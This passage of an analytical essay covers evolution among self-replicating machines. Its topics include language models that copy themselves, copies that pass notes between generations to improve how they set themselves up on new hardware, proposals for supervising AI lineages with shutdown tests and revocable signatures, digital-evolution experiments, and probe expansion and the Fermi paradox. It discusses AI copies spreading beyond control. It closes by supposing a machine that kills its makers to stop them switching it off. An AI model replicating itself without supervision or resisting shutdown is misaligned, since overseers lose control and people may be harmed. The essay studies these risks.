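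A population of exact copies would not evolve either, as Hintze notes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026). He therefore built tiny language models that copy themselves imperfectly.

Each of these models can write out a short text when prompted. A computer runs the text as a program, which builds a new model and trains it to write out the same text. The computer uses the text both as instructions and as data to copy, as von Neumann's machine does with its tape. The new model sometimes gets a character wrong when it writes out the text, and these errors are mutations.

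In the first version, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and the rest could not reproduce because errors had broken the program. Hintze then added text that the computer would ignore. In one offspring, "ever" became "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the mistake. The models thus had heritable variation, though this mistake did not affect their reproduction.

To see whether selection could improve copying, Hintze started a population of 100 models with a deliberately poor copier, which made exact copies only 5.5% of the time. He also gave it settings that mutations could change gradually without breaking the program. Each model got the same amount of computing and used whatever was left after its own training to make offspring. A program then picked the next 100 models at random from all the offspring, without scoring them. After 16 generations, the models that could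 still reproduce made exact copies 92% of the time on average. Two mutations accounted for most of the improvement, and every model that could still reproduce carried both.

This is much closer to feral selection than breeding robots is, because nobody chose the better copiers. But Hintze supplied the computers and limited the population to 100, and an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the first genome. The main result comes from a single population, which nearly failed in its early generations, when only about a tenth of the models could reproduce.

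The outcome of selection depends heavily on which traits the environment favors, as an earlier attempt shows. In that attempt, models that needed less computing for their training were more likely to become parents. One mutant hardly trained at all, so it took 99 of the 100 places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

### Why the copies might stop changing

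Selection for accurate copying can eventually remove the variation that selection needs. In another experiment, Hintze's models passed on their weights directly, with small random changes, while he selected them for success at a simple game. He ran 400 populations at four mutation rates. Most of those with the highest rate died out, but twelve survived by independently disabling the line of code that made the changes, after which every copy was exact.

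These populations resemble the locked copies in Harris's model. None of the 400 came close to mastering the game, so a population could become very good at preserving itself without becoming good at much else.

Large models face a different problem, because training a good copy takes a lot of computing time. Hintze had a model with 600 million parameters, small by current standards, generate text to train a new one. After two or three days on one powerful processor, the new model copied the genome almost perfectly, but on standard tests it beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. Better copies would take longer, and he estimates that making 100 of them would take one consumer graphics card about four and a half years.

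A large model can therefore copy its weights with little computation but without evolving, or it can train offspring that vary but lose much of what it had learned. Hintze suggests a third possibility, which he did not test. A model could copy its weights exactly and then train the copy a little further on a collection of text that it inherits and changes.

Anthropic's study suggests an even simpler way to meet Lewontin's three conditions. Volný reports that when a small model passed notes on its successes and failures to the next copy, the rate at which copies set themselves up on new hardware rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. This improvement falls under the second term of the Price equation, because the copies changed between generations without any of them reproducing more than the rest. But if several lines of copies had different notes and competed for the same devices, the line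 with the best notes would spread. All three conditions would then hold, even though every copy had identical weights.

### Could a person and an AI be one unit?

A combination of a person and a machine might also multiply as a unit. Evolution has produced such units before. The mitochondria in our cells descend from free-living bacteria but now reproduce only as part of a larger cell. Biologists call such a change a major transition in individuality, because selection begins to act on the combination as a whole.

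Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that outside conditions can start this process, much as scaffolding holds up an unfinished building. One of his examples is an experiment with red and green bacteria in 60 small wells. Every two days, the experimenters picked the 30 communities with the most even mixture, which looked yellow, and used each to start two new communities. The mixture survived, but when they picked communities at random instead, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds. The two kinds of bacteria had not evolved to cooperate beforehand, but the rule for starting new communities made them succeed or fail together.

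Rainey suggests that selection could act on people and AI together if every child received an AI device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Children would then inherit both genes and AI from their parents, and if some combinations led to more surviving children than others, selection would act on the combination. In his 2026 paper, he distinguishes this from two other possibilities. AI systems might reproduce by themselves and form partnerships with people, as in other symbioses, or they might never reproduce but still change which people have the most children.

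Rainey argued in 2023 that such a transition could happen soon, while the later paper calls its own analysis speculative. The caution seems right, because differences between families' devices would have to last for many human generations. AI models now change every few months, and a company that sent the same update to every device would erase the inherited differences. A law might force families to keep their own versions, but this would be a worrying form of breeder selection.

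Combinations of firms and AI seem more plausible, because they could reproduce much faster. Rainey suggests that an AI system might one day store a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods, and that this system could be moved elsewhere and recruit new staff. The new firm would closely resemble the old one, so firms would have the heredity they now mostly lack. A robot maker of this kind could found hundreds of daughter firms, and market competition would favour the versions that founded the most. People who followed the system's routines would be the most likely to keep their jobs.

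A combination that includes people is not yet a successor to life. But Rainey warns that the partner that starts a transition may not end up controlling it. Mitochondria lost most of their genes and now depend on the cell's nucleus, and he thinks people could become similarly subordinate. The comparison is slightly reassuring because cells have kept their mitochondria for as long as they have needed them, but an AI that no longer needed people would not have that reason to keep them.

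### Measuring whether a system could evolve

Most tests of AI systems measure what a single system can do. Rana and Singh want regulators to also ask whether it could become a lineage. The properties they would check, including independent copying and persistent changes, distinguish existing systems quite well. Pan's systems could copy themselves, but nothing in the test made the copies differ. Continual Harness, an AI agent that Rana and Singh cite, rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory as it works, so it has variation and persistence without necessarily reproducing. Hintze's tiny models have copying, heredity, variation and selection, but no access to the outside world.

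Rana and Singh also propose conditions for releasing powerful agents. An agent should not be able to obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, an independent log would record its riskier actions, and developers would have to pass shutdown tests agreed in advance.

These rules would make an uncontrolled lineage less likely, but most of them set yes-or-no conditions, while the danger is a matter of degree. A system whose copies leave an average of 0.2 successors each will die out, while one whose copies leave 1.2 will grow about sixfold in ten generations. Regulators would need to know this number and how much of the difference between copies is inherited. The lineage records that Rana and Singh recommend could help measure both if they showed which copy started which and what each one changed.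 An escaped system probably wouldn't keep such records, so developers would have to take these measurements in closed tests before release.

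## Many kinds or one? Niches and diversity among artificial replicators

In Hintze's experiments with tiny language models, selection made populations more uniform. But life on Earth has split into millions of species under selection. Whether machines would become more alike or split into many kinds depends largely on what they compete for.

### When one kind wins

The usual starting point is competitive exclusion, the principle that two kinds living on one resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely. Suppose an asteroid supplies enough ore for 1,000 machines, initially 500 each of two types, and one type makes 10% more copies per generation. After about 73 generations, the expected number of the slower type falls below one. With a 1% advantage, this takes nearly 700 generations. Even if the types were equal, drift would eventually remove one.

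Both types can last if they have different niches. A niche is a set of resources and conditions that one kind of replicator uses better than others do. Suppose iron ore supports 500 machines, aluminium ore supports another 500, and each type can use only one ore. If there are 600 iron machines and 400 aluminium machines, the iron machines leave an average of 0.83 copies each and the aluminium machines 1.25, which brings the numbers back to 500 each. A type does better while it is rare because it has fewer competitors for its resource. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection.

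A third kind of machine might spend half its time on each ore. If it mines as fast as the specialists, it leaves one copy on average, just as they do. If switching makes it 20% slower, it leaves 0.8 copies and dies out. If sharing parts between the two jobs makes it 10% faster, it leaves 1.1 copies and replaces both specialists. So two resources will maintain two kinds of machine only if being good at one job makes a machine worse at the other.

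### Nine resources, six species

Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, tested how the supply of resources affects diversity. They used Avida and kept each population at 3,000 self-copying programs. A program could copy itself faster if it performed any of nine logical operations. Each operation drew on its own resource, which ran down as more programs used it and refilled at a steady rate. Every run began with a program that could copy itself but perform none of the operations. There was about one mutation for every two copies. The programs had no predators or parasites, and none had a fixed location.

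The researchers varied the refill rate about a millionfold and ran the experiment 25 times at each rate. The programs don't mate, so a species here means a cluster of programs closely related by descent. At the lowest rates, the operations earned too little to be worth performing, and the winners lived on the same basic energy allowance as their ancestor. At the highest rate, no resource ran short, so rare types had no advantage and one fast-copying species took over. At intermediate rates, several species evolved and stayed distinct, up to six. In one community of six, one species lived on a single resource and another used five, but each used more of at least one resource than any other species did.

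*Trade-off shapes diversity in eco-evolutionary dynamics* describes the same hump-shaped pattern among plankton, microbes, plants and animals, and says that biologists do not understand it well. If machines followed this pattern, a young colony with plenty of ore might consist of one fast-copying kind and diversify only when ore became scarce. Without the cap of 3,000 programs, however, a richer supply would have supported more programs until resources ran short again. A colony limited only by ore would therefore not remain a single kind for long.

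### Living off other programs

Chow and her colleagues supplied the nine resources, but in Tierra, an earlier digital world, programs became resources for one another. The biologist Thomas Ray started Tierra with one self-copying program of 80 instructions in a memory that could hold 60,000 (*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, 1991). Once the memory was 80% full, the system began deleting programs, starting with those that had made the most errors and, in general, the older ones.

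The first parasites came from a very small change. The ancestor used short patterns of instructions as markers, one of which showed where its copying routine began and another where the whole program ended. Changing a single bit could turn the copying marker into the end marker. A program with this mutation measured itself as only 45 instructions long and copied only that much, so its offspring had no copying routine. But Tierra let programs run each other's code, and the offspring could use the routine of a neighbour. Because it was so short, it also took less time to copy. Over about a billion instructions of running time, an arms race followed:

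| Length in instructions | Way of life |
|---|---|
| 80 | The ancestor, which copied itself without help |
| 45 | A parasite that used the ancestor's copying routine |
| 79 | A self-copier that resisted this parasite |
| 51 | A parasite that could live off the resistant type |
| 80, with 19 changes | A "hyper-parasite" that made parasites copy it instead of themselves |
| 61 | A program that could copy itself only beside similar programs |
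| 27 | A cheat that sat between such programs and took over their processors |

Ray had designed none of these ways of life. When hosts became rare, most parasites were too far from a copying routine, so they did badly and the hosts recovered. Neither type could eliminate the other. Exploitation could also reduce diversity. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left a fairly uniform community, which the cheats later invaded. Some writers on space travel imagine probes that live by preying on other probes. These predators would have a similar niche.

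Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, also switched off mutation and made self-copiers of different lengths compete. Programs of 79 and 80 instructions were so evenly matched that they settled into a repeating cycle, and neither disappeared. Programs of 79 instructions had a marked advantage only against rivals of about 90 instructions or more. The principle of competitive exclusion may therefore be of little use for predicting what happens between near-equals over any period that matters. Ray studied ecology in detail only in runs that favoured short programs, and this bias may have made parasites more successful.

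### Copies out of random code

Ray and Chow each began with a hand-written self-copying program. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) began with 131,072 strings of 64 random characters. In each round, a computer joined the strings in pairs, ran each pair as one program for a limited time and then split them again. The programs could overwrite themselves and each other, and nothing scored them. Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs.

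At first this greatly reduced variety. A self-copier that doubles every round needs only 17 rounds to fill such a population, which leaves little time for a rival to appear. The paper describes an even more uniform result in earlier work by Walter Fontana, whose programs took other programs as input and produced new ones. His populations often ended up containing only the program that returns its input, because this program produces another copy of itself when given one.

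Self-copiers took over more slowly when 32,400 programs were placed on a grid and each could interact only with programs up to two squares away. The self-copiers spread as a wave, and different versions could coexist and compete. In a grid experiment with another programming language, one self-copier filled the whole space and its descendants then diverged. Several versions remained after 20,000 steps, though they differed only slightly. Machines spread across many asteroids would be more like the grid than the well-mixed population, even if light delay had no effect.

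Self-copiers did not appear in every language. In one with a single instruction, the shortest self-copier the researchers could write took up 60 of the 64 available characters, and none arose in billions of program runs. They thought that in most of their other experiments self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, casts doubt on this. It used a new test that detects a self-copier before it spreads, and found that the original process examined about 5 million programs on average before producing one. Purely random strings took 29 million, but random strings in which half the characters were working instructions took only 450,000. Self-copiers could appear without interaction between programs, though they needed it to spread. This spread reduced variety because space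 was fixed and each copy overwrote something else.

### Does the novelty run out?

Ray hoped that Tierra would evolve without limit, as life seems to have done since the first animals. According to a page from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, Tierra, like other digital evolution systems, eventually stops producing novelty. The experiments partly support this. In Avida, the number of species levelled off, although new species still appeared and occasionally one displaced two others. In Tierra, a run of 526 million instructions produced programs of 366 different lengths, and a run almost five times as long produced 1,180, only about three times as many. These were separate runs, and length is a crude measure of novelty, but the comparison suggests that new types became less frequent.

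Tierra kept changing, however. Programs of one or two lengths dominated its populations for long periods, and then the populations changed abruptly. At the end of a run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found a program that copied three instructions in each pass through its copying loop instead of one, a technique programmers also use to save time. Even this run was very short by the standards of life. At the ancestor's speed, 15 billion instructions are enough for about 18 million copies, fewer than the number of bacteria that can live in a drop of broth.

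I put more weight on how little these worlds contain than on how briefly they run. Nine operations can support only a limited number of specialists, and a program that can affect only memory and processor time has few new ways to live. On Earth, organisms keep creating resources for others. Chow and colleagues point out that bacteria fed a single sugar can split into types, some of which live on the waste of the rest. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* makes a similar point about animals, which found new ways of living, such as burrowing, without wiping out bacteria. Some bacteria moved into animals' guts. Machines might mine one another's scrap or sell each other repairs, so a population that began with one kind of ore need not stay limited to one niche.

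### Why machines might be more alike than animals

Machines could adopt useful features from other lineages, which animals usually can't do across species. If one lineage invents a better drill, its competitors might copy the drill before they die out. All the lineages would then survive with the same drill, so copying could preserve many lineages while reducing the number of kinds. It would also weaken selection between lineages, as inherited learning does in Lo and Zhao's model. Copying wouldn't remove every difference, though, because some features are useful only in certain environments. A machine that works in deep water, for example, has no use for wings.

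A machine with a general-purpose body might fill several niches without splitting into different kinds. It could change its software and tools when it moved from iron to aluminium, whereas a bird can't exchange its beak. Its success would depend on how much this flexibility slowed it down. In the earlier example, a generalist that lost 20% of its speed died out, but one that lost nothing could coexist with the specialists. Better engineering might reduce the loss but could hardly eliminate it for every job, because a machine that carries a smelter everywhere is heavier than one that doesn't.

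Economies of scale also favour uniformity. Suppose each design requires 10,000 tonnes of factory equipment, plus 10 tonnes of material per machine. If two niches need 1,000 machines each, a single design for both takes 15 tonnes per machine, including its share of the equipment, while two specialised designs take 20. The specialised machines have to be a third better to justify the extra material. If each niche needs a million machines, they have to be only about 0.05% better. Economies of scale would therefore keep a small colony uniform but would have much less effect on a very large one.

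They also turn the advantage of being rare into a disadvantage. The first ten machines of a new design would take 1,010 tonnes each, so blind selection would probably eliminate the design even if it would be excellent in large numbers. A designer who foresaw the benefits might build the factory anyway. In this respect, machines that plan could end up more diverse than machines that evolve blindly.

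### Variety as a hedge

Even a lineage with only one resource may do better if its members differ. Lo and Zhao's model shows why, and can be illustrated with machines around a star that is quiet in 70% of generations and stormy in 30%. Machines with thin shells leave two copies in a quiet generation and none in a stormy one. The reverse is true of machines with thick shells. All the machines face the same weather, which nobody can predict.

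Let p be the chance of a quiet generation, f the fraction of the lineage with thin shells, and m the number of copies a successful machine leaves. The lineage multiplies by m × f in a quiet generation and by m × (1 − f) in a stormy one. Because growth multiplies over time, the long-run result depends on the average of its logarithm:

expected log growth = ln m + p × ln f + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f equals p, so the lineage should give 70% of its machines thin shells. With any other split, it loses

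p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)]

With an even split, half the machines leave two copies each in any weather, so the lineage stays the same size. A lineage with a 70:30 split grows by 40% in quiet generations and shrinks by 40% in stormy ones. After seven quiet generations and three stormy ones, it is about 2.3 times its original size, and after 50 generations in the same proportions, it is about 61 times its original size. The even split's logarithmic growth rate is 0.082 per generation lower than the 70:30 split's. The split doesn't have to be exact, since a 60:40 split lowers the rate by only about 0.022.

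If every machine has a thin shell, the lineage doubles in each quiet generation and dies out in the first storm, so it has less than a 3% chance of surviving ten generations. Yet its average number of descendants after ten generations is about 29 per original machine, compared with about 4 for the 70:30 lineage, because the few lineages that survive have grown 1,024-fold. A designer who maximised this average would therefore give every machine a thin shell, even though such a lineage almost always dies out.

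The argument depends on the machines sharing the same risk. If each machine faced separate storms, a large lineage with only thin shells would grow by 40% per generation, and a 70:30 lineage by only 16%. A lineage spread over many stars with unrelated weather would be close to this situation, so it would have less reason to vary its machines. Isolated colonies, or machines that all ran the same vulnerable software, would have more reason to vary.

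Lo and Zhao also show that a population's growth in the next generation depends only on its members' average behaviour, not on which lineage they belong to. Seven hundred thin-shelled machines from one lineage and 300 thick-shelled machines from another would grow as much in the next generation as a single lineage with the same mixture. But the first storm would wipe out the thin-shelled lineage, and the first quiet generation would wipe out the thick-shelled one. Only a lineage that keeps producing both kinds would last. Shared risk therefore favours variety within a lineage, but doesn't by itself maintain a variety of lineages.

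### Many tools or many lineages?

A visitor who found both kinds of shell around the star could not tell by looking whether they belonged to one lineage or two. The same is true of a mining colony with drills, haulers and smelters. If one plan describes all of them and the colony reproduces as a whole, the drills don't compete with the haulers, just as liver cells don't compete with skin cells. Selection can still act on whole colonies, since one with a better mix of tools may found more daughter colonies. A singleton could own a million kinds of machine without any of them being its rival. But two fleets of identical machines with different owners would be separate lineages and might compete fiercely for the same ore.

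A kind of machine is a lineage of its own, rather than just a tool, if an inherited change in it can get more of that kind built at the expense of the rest. Needing help to reproduce doesn't make it a tool, since Tierra's parasites needed help too and still formed their own lineages. If the colony's plan sets the number of drills at 100, a change in the drill can't get more drills built, however useful it is. But suppose each drill orders its own replacements, and one has a heritable fault that makes it order 10% too many. That drill would have about 100 descendants after 48 generations, as many drills as the colony was supposed to have in total. They would use up metal meant for haulers and smelters, much as a tumour uses up the body's resources. The owner's collection of tools would then contain a competing lineage that nobody had designed.

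## Would selection drive machines into space?

A drill that orders too many copies of itself eventually uses up its colony's metal, but a lineage that can reach other stars can find more. At the edge of such an expansion, selection favours speed. Suppose stars are 5 light-years apart and probes travel at 1% of the speed of light, so each journey takes 500 years. A lineage that spends another 500 years building probes at each star advances 5,000 light-years in a million years. One that spends 250 years advances about 6,700. The faster lineage reaches each new star first, so before long only its descendants are at the edge, even if the slower lineage makes better machines or more of them.

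A lineage could gain the same 1,700 light-years by flying twice as fast or by stopping only at every other star. But faster and longer flights are probably more dangerous. The radio astronomer Frank Drake (1985) discusses one possible hazard, stray particles about a centimetre across. A one-gram particle would hit a probe moving at 1% of the speed of light with roughly the energy of a tonne of TNT. Drake says that studies of meteors don't support the idea that such particles are a hazard, at least in the inner solar system, but no spacecraft has yet travelled between the stars at such speeds.

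Biologists distinguish r-strategists, such as weeds, which multiply quickly on open ground, from K-strategists, which do well in crowded places. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) predicts that probes would be r-strategists, because a star system holds far more material than a probe needs to copy itself. Crowding would matter later, after the edge of the expansion had moved on.

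### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, turned this race into a mathematical model. He pictures stars, and any other places with useful resources, as oases in a desert. Colonies grow at the oases and launch "seeds" towards new ones. His main assumptions are:

- Nothing travels faster than light, and all colonies have the same technology, which has stopped improving.
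- Colonists want different things, or their wants can change, and each colony acts on its own.
- An empty oasis belongs to whoever lands there first.
- The expansion has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the edge.

Let x be the distance a seed travels, T the time from one landing to the next, and G the average number of a colony's seeds that survive to found new colonies. The colonists at the edge are then those with the highest possible

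x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

Hanson finds that at a stable edge G equals 1, meaning that on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives. Suppose one seed in ten survives a flight of 5 light-years, which takes 500 years. A colony that waits 500 years before launching can send 20 seeds and founds two new colonies on average. One that launches after 400 years can send only ten and founds one. The second lineage doesn't grow in number, but it advances about 5,560 light-years in a million years, compared with 5,000 for the first. In practice G would have to be slightly above 1, because a lineage that only just replaces itself eventually dies out by chance.

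In the model, toughness is also very valuable to a seed. If every light-year carries the same risk and only one seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving that risk raises the survival rate to one in a million, and halving it again raises it to one in a thousand. A colony would therefore do better to make only a tiny fraction as many seeds if those seeds were much harder to destroy.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) describes what such colonists might be like. They spend almost nothing on luxuries, strip each oasis as fast as they can and don't care what happens to it after their seeds have left. Those who fall behind find the best oases taken, have to stay longer at poorer ones and take wild risks for a chance to catch up. They sound much like Carlsmith's locusts, though Hanson thinks they could still find value and happiness in their lives, as people at subsistence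 level have through most of history.

In 1998 Hanson suggested that a wave of colonization might already have passed through our part of the galaxy. The colonists would have left behind starlight and other resources that took too long to exploit, which Hanson compares to a wildfire burning the kindling and leaving the tree trunks. If so, astronomers might eventually see a wall of activity in the distance, or find wreckage and a suspicious shortage of whatever supports the fastest growth.

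This is much less likely under the analysis in Hanson's 2008 chapter. Colonies far behind the edge have almost no chance of catching up, so there is only weak selection against leaving a few settlers behind, and Hanson expects some to stay. If settlers remained at one oasis in a million and the number of occupied oases doubled every 10,000 years, they would refill the whole burnt region in about 200,000 years, and it would be full of activity rather than silent.

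Wei Dai had suggested by email that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders, leaving the interior of each region fairly untouched. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long. Dai seems right that the race needn't determine how machines live behind the edge, where most of them would eventually be. Crowding, niches and defence would matter more there than speed.

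Selection at the edge also needs enough generations to produce faster designs. With stops every 5 light-years, a lineage passes through 20,000 generations while crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range settlement, where competition has less influence because there are few generations. If probes flew 5,000 light-years at a time, they would cross the galaxy in 20 generations. The fastest of the original designs would still win, but a better one would have few generations in which to evolve.

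Hanson sees at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years, but he doesn't claim that all this will happen.

### Could anyone call off the race?

The race depends heavily on the rule that an empty star belongs to whoever arrives first. If colonies respected claims made in advance, a lineage could arrive late at a distant star it owned without losing it, and spend the time on music or mathematics instead. Hanson assumes that nobody could enforce such claims against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The owner would need guards already at the star, or weapons able to hit a small, distant target that might change course.

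Agreement about behaviour could also stop the race. A strong central government, such as Bostrom's singleton, could keep every colonist slow, but Hanson points out that it would have to act early. It can catch colonists who break the rules only while technology near the home star is still improving, because it can then send better ships after them.

For example, suppose some rebels leave 1,000 years before their pursuers and average 0.5% of the speed of light, including stops. Pursuers who average twice that speed catch them after another 1,000 years, 10 light-years from home. Pursuers who are only 2% faster need 50,000 years, and by then the rebels are 255 light-years away and may have settled thousands of stars. A society wanting to prevent the race would therefore need to establish control before its technology matured.

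Competition may produce some cooperation. Hanson imagines "threads" of related colonies that stretch back from the edge, keep predators out and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Threads that did this well would slowly take over more of the edge. But this cooperation would make them spread faster, so it wouldn't leave time for other pursuits, such as music.

### Is one expanding lineage enough?

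All this assumes that machines start travelling between stars. Selection may never lead them to do so, because such a flight brings no reward for centuries. One of Walton's readers added that every space journey so far had made an economic loss, and that colonizing space might be too hard "even for the AIs".

Comets might provide a more gradual route. Hanson lists them among the possible oases, and the Sun's most distant comets may orbit a light-year or more away. A lineage that adapted to comets further and further out could considerably shorten the gap to the next star. But at one light-year, sunlight is about four billion times weaker than on Earth. Machines would need another source of energy long before that, perhaps nuclear fuel, and they would have to gain enough from each step outwards to take the next. Machines that can plan could build an interstellar probe without any ancestor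 having benefited from a shorter trip, but nobody knows whether a gradual route exists for machines that can't.

Machines could also thrive at home by using their own star more efficiently. The usual reply is that a single lineage could fill the galaxy. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson wrote that colonists who travel too slowly, stay too long or choose not to replicate "become outnumbered by others". Five years later, he used the same reasoning against Robert Bradbury, who had suggested that advanced life would prefer to be invisible and not spread. Hanson (2003) replied that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control of the universe.

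The reply's arithmetic is correct. If 999 lineages keep to their own stars and another settles the rest of a galaxy of 100 billion, the 999 end up with about one star in 100 million. They may lose nothing, since Hanson thinks that invading a developed oasis would take more resources than it yielded. Selection would then leave nearly all machines in lineages that travel, but it wouldn't make any particular lineage travel or harm those that stayed.

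However, a single expanding lineage may fail. Suppose the number of new colonies each colony founds follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.1. A lineage that starts with one colony has about an 82% chance of dying out, usually within a few generations. With an average of 2, the chance is about 20%. Ten independent attempts with an average of 1.1 have about an 86% chance of producing at least one lineage that lasts. So one lineage is enough to fill a galaxy only if it survives its first few generations, and a galaxy with very few attempts could remain empty by chance.

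The inclination to expand must also persist. In 1998 Geoffrey Landis proposed that colonization might spread through the galaxy as water percolates through rock, leaving large areas dry. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes conditions under which this could happen, including short travel ranges and a chance below some critical value that a colony will expand further. Suppose every expanding colony founds three others. If only 30% of those are inclined to keep expanding, each colony leaves an average of 0.9 expanding successors, and the expansion stops. At 40%, the average is 1.2 and the expansion continues.

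Selection could move a lineage across this threshold. If some colonies pass on the inclination to expand 40% of the time and others 30%, and their descendants inherit this difference, the first kind increases while the second disappears. Unsettled areas would last only if no lineage exceeded the threshold, or if they were surrounded by colonies that had stopped expanding and no probe could fly past. Percolation therefore explains gaps better among short-range settlers than among machines that can cross long distances and vary in their tendency to expand.

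### Tipler's missing probe

If one lineage is enough, it is odd that none has arrived. The Fermi question, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is why we see no sign of other civilizations or their machines if spreading through the galaxy is feasible. In 1975 Michael Hart concluded from their absence that there are no others in our galaxy. According to Gizmodo, he estimated that colonists travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in two million years, even with pauses to establish each colony. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the argument with von Neumann's machines:

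1. A civilization with self-replicating probes needs to build only the first few, because later ones use material from the stars they visit.
2. The probes multiply and reach every star in the galaxy in a small fraction of its age.
3. Any civilization capable of interstellar communication would eventually have reason to send such probes.
4. No probe is here, so no such civilization has arisen.

The third step includes civilizations with no interest in territory. In a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes*, Tipler says probes have advantages even for a civilization that only wants to exchange information.

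*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* gives between 4 million and 300 million years as the time needed to fill the galaxy. It also estimates how many probes should be in our solar system now, by multiplying the number of societies that have ever existed (including colonies), the fraction that send probes, the number of missions each sends, and the fraction of the galaxy that each mission reaches. The lowest assumptions give

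100,000 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 100 probes

and the highest give 100 billion. The result looks absurd, as Wiley intends, but it depends on starting with at least 100,000 societies. If there has been only one, namely ours, the absurdity disappears.

Tipler's fourth step also assumes that we would have noticed a probe. Freitas, in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985), calls the whole argument a "sophism". Nobody has searched the asteroid belt or the outer solar system well enough to rule out a small machine that wasn't built to attract attention. But this objection weakens as probes multiply. Astronomers could easily miss one car-sized machine, but they would probably notice a population that had been taking asteroids apart for a hundred million years.

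Sagan and Newman replied to Tipler in 1983. Besides warning of mutant probes, they argued that violent and territorial civilizations would destroy themselves soon after inventing weapons capable of it. In a passage that Hanson quotes, they conclude that the societies that last long enough to colonize widely are "precisely those least likely to engage in aggressive galactic imperialism". This is also an argument from selection, but selection that happens at home, before expansion begins. It might well remove the most warlike civilizations, but it wouldn't stop selection from favouring faster colonists among the descendants of the peaceful ones, and a civilization need not be aggressive to send probes to empty stars. Sagan and Newman had also modelled colonization as a slow diffusion with no population growth, even though self-replicating probes are meant to multiply.

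Their claim that wise civilizations would refuse to build such probes has a further weakness. In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) points out that civilizations are seldom united, and that a few individuals could break a ban once the technology is good enough. So the ban would have to hold against every small group in every civilization for billions of years.

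Wiley also thinks the danger of mutants is exaggerated. Filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion replications. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never get cancer. The comparison works for a single wave of exploration. But if a machine at each of 100 billion stars replaced itself every 1,000 years for a billion years, there would be 100,000 trillion copies, ten times the number of cell divisions in a human body. To last that long, successors would need much better protection against mutation than our cells have, though earlier calculations of checksum errors suggest that this is possible for their stored plans.

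### Would the probes eat each other?

In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutant probes might limit the number of probes by preying on others. A probe contains refined metal and finished parts, so a mutant that took other probes apart could copy itself with less work than a machine that mined ore. If such predators became common, the galaxy might contain few probes of any kind.

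Forgan tested this with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for foxes and rabbits. Let R be the number of ordinary probes (the prey) around one star and P the number of predators, both in thousands:

change in R = b × R × (1 − R/K) − d × R × P

change in P = e × R × P − m × P

Here b is the growth rate of the prey, K is the largest number of prey the star can support, d measures how quickly predators destroy prey, e affects how much the predator population grows from eating them, and m is the rate at which predators break down. Forgan applied the equations to 500 stars in a ring around the centre of the galaxy, where both kinds of probe travelled along a network of routes between neighbouring stars.

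In one run, b was 0.6, d was 1.333, K was 20, and e and m were both 1. The populations rose and fell in cycles of about nine million years before settling down. Ignoring travel between stars, the equations give a final population of about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star. That is 95% fewer prey than the 20,000 each star could have supported. Although this reduction seems to fit Chyba and Hand's argument, 1,000 probes around every star would leave the Fermi question largely unchanged. Forgan also varied growth rates, resources and travel between stars, and substantial numbers of prey always survived.

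*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* finds a mistake in the comparison with foxes. A fox can't live on grass, but a predatory probe could probably still mine ore, since its ancestors could. In the revised model, predators can therefore multiply without any prey, and a small proportion of prey mutate into predators. The ordinary probes then die out, and the predators take over the galaxy, multiplying about as fast as the original probes would have without them.

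Predators could limit the total number of probes only if they broke down faster than ore alone let them multiply, or if they had lost the ability to use ore. They could lose that ability, particularly if designers linked the system that recognises other probes to the one that finds food, so that a single mutation damaged both. But a lineage of predators that could still mine would have an obvious advantage over one that couldn't.

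Predators would also have trouble catching probes at the edge. Wiley observes that the prey are all moving outwards at full speed and that predators must also stop to rebuild. A predator that appears 1,000 light-years behind the edge and travels no faster than its prey stays 1,000 light-years behind. Predation might therefore change which machines live in the interior without delaying the expansion, so it seems a poor explanation for an empty sky.

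### Quiet machines and the silent sky

Rees and Livio suggested that if civilizations usually give way to machines with no evolved urge to expand, we shouldn't expect to see them. Walton replies in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* that machines aggressive enough to destroy their makers would be unlikely to lose all interest in expansion. He thinks it more plausible that the machines destroy themselves too, or that we are the first in our galaxy to get this far.

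His reply works only against the combined claim that AI kills every civilization and then stays at home. Rees and Livio don't need to assume that AI kills every civilization. Their machines might outlive makers who died of other causes, or gradually replace them, as Rees and Livio expect to happen on Earth. Even lethal machines might have limited aims. If a machine killed its makers to stop them from switching it off, the threat would be gone, and if its only aim was to finish a calculation, it might have no use for another star.

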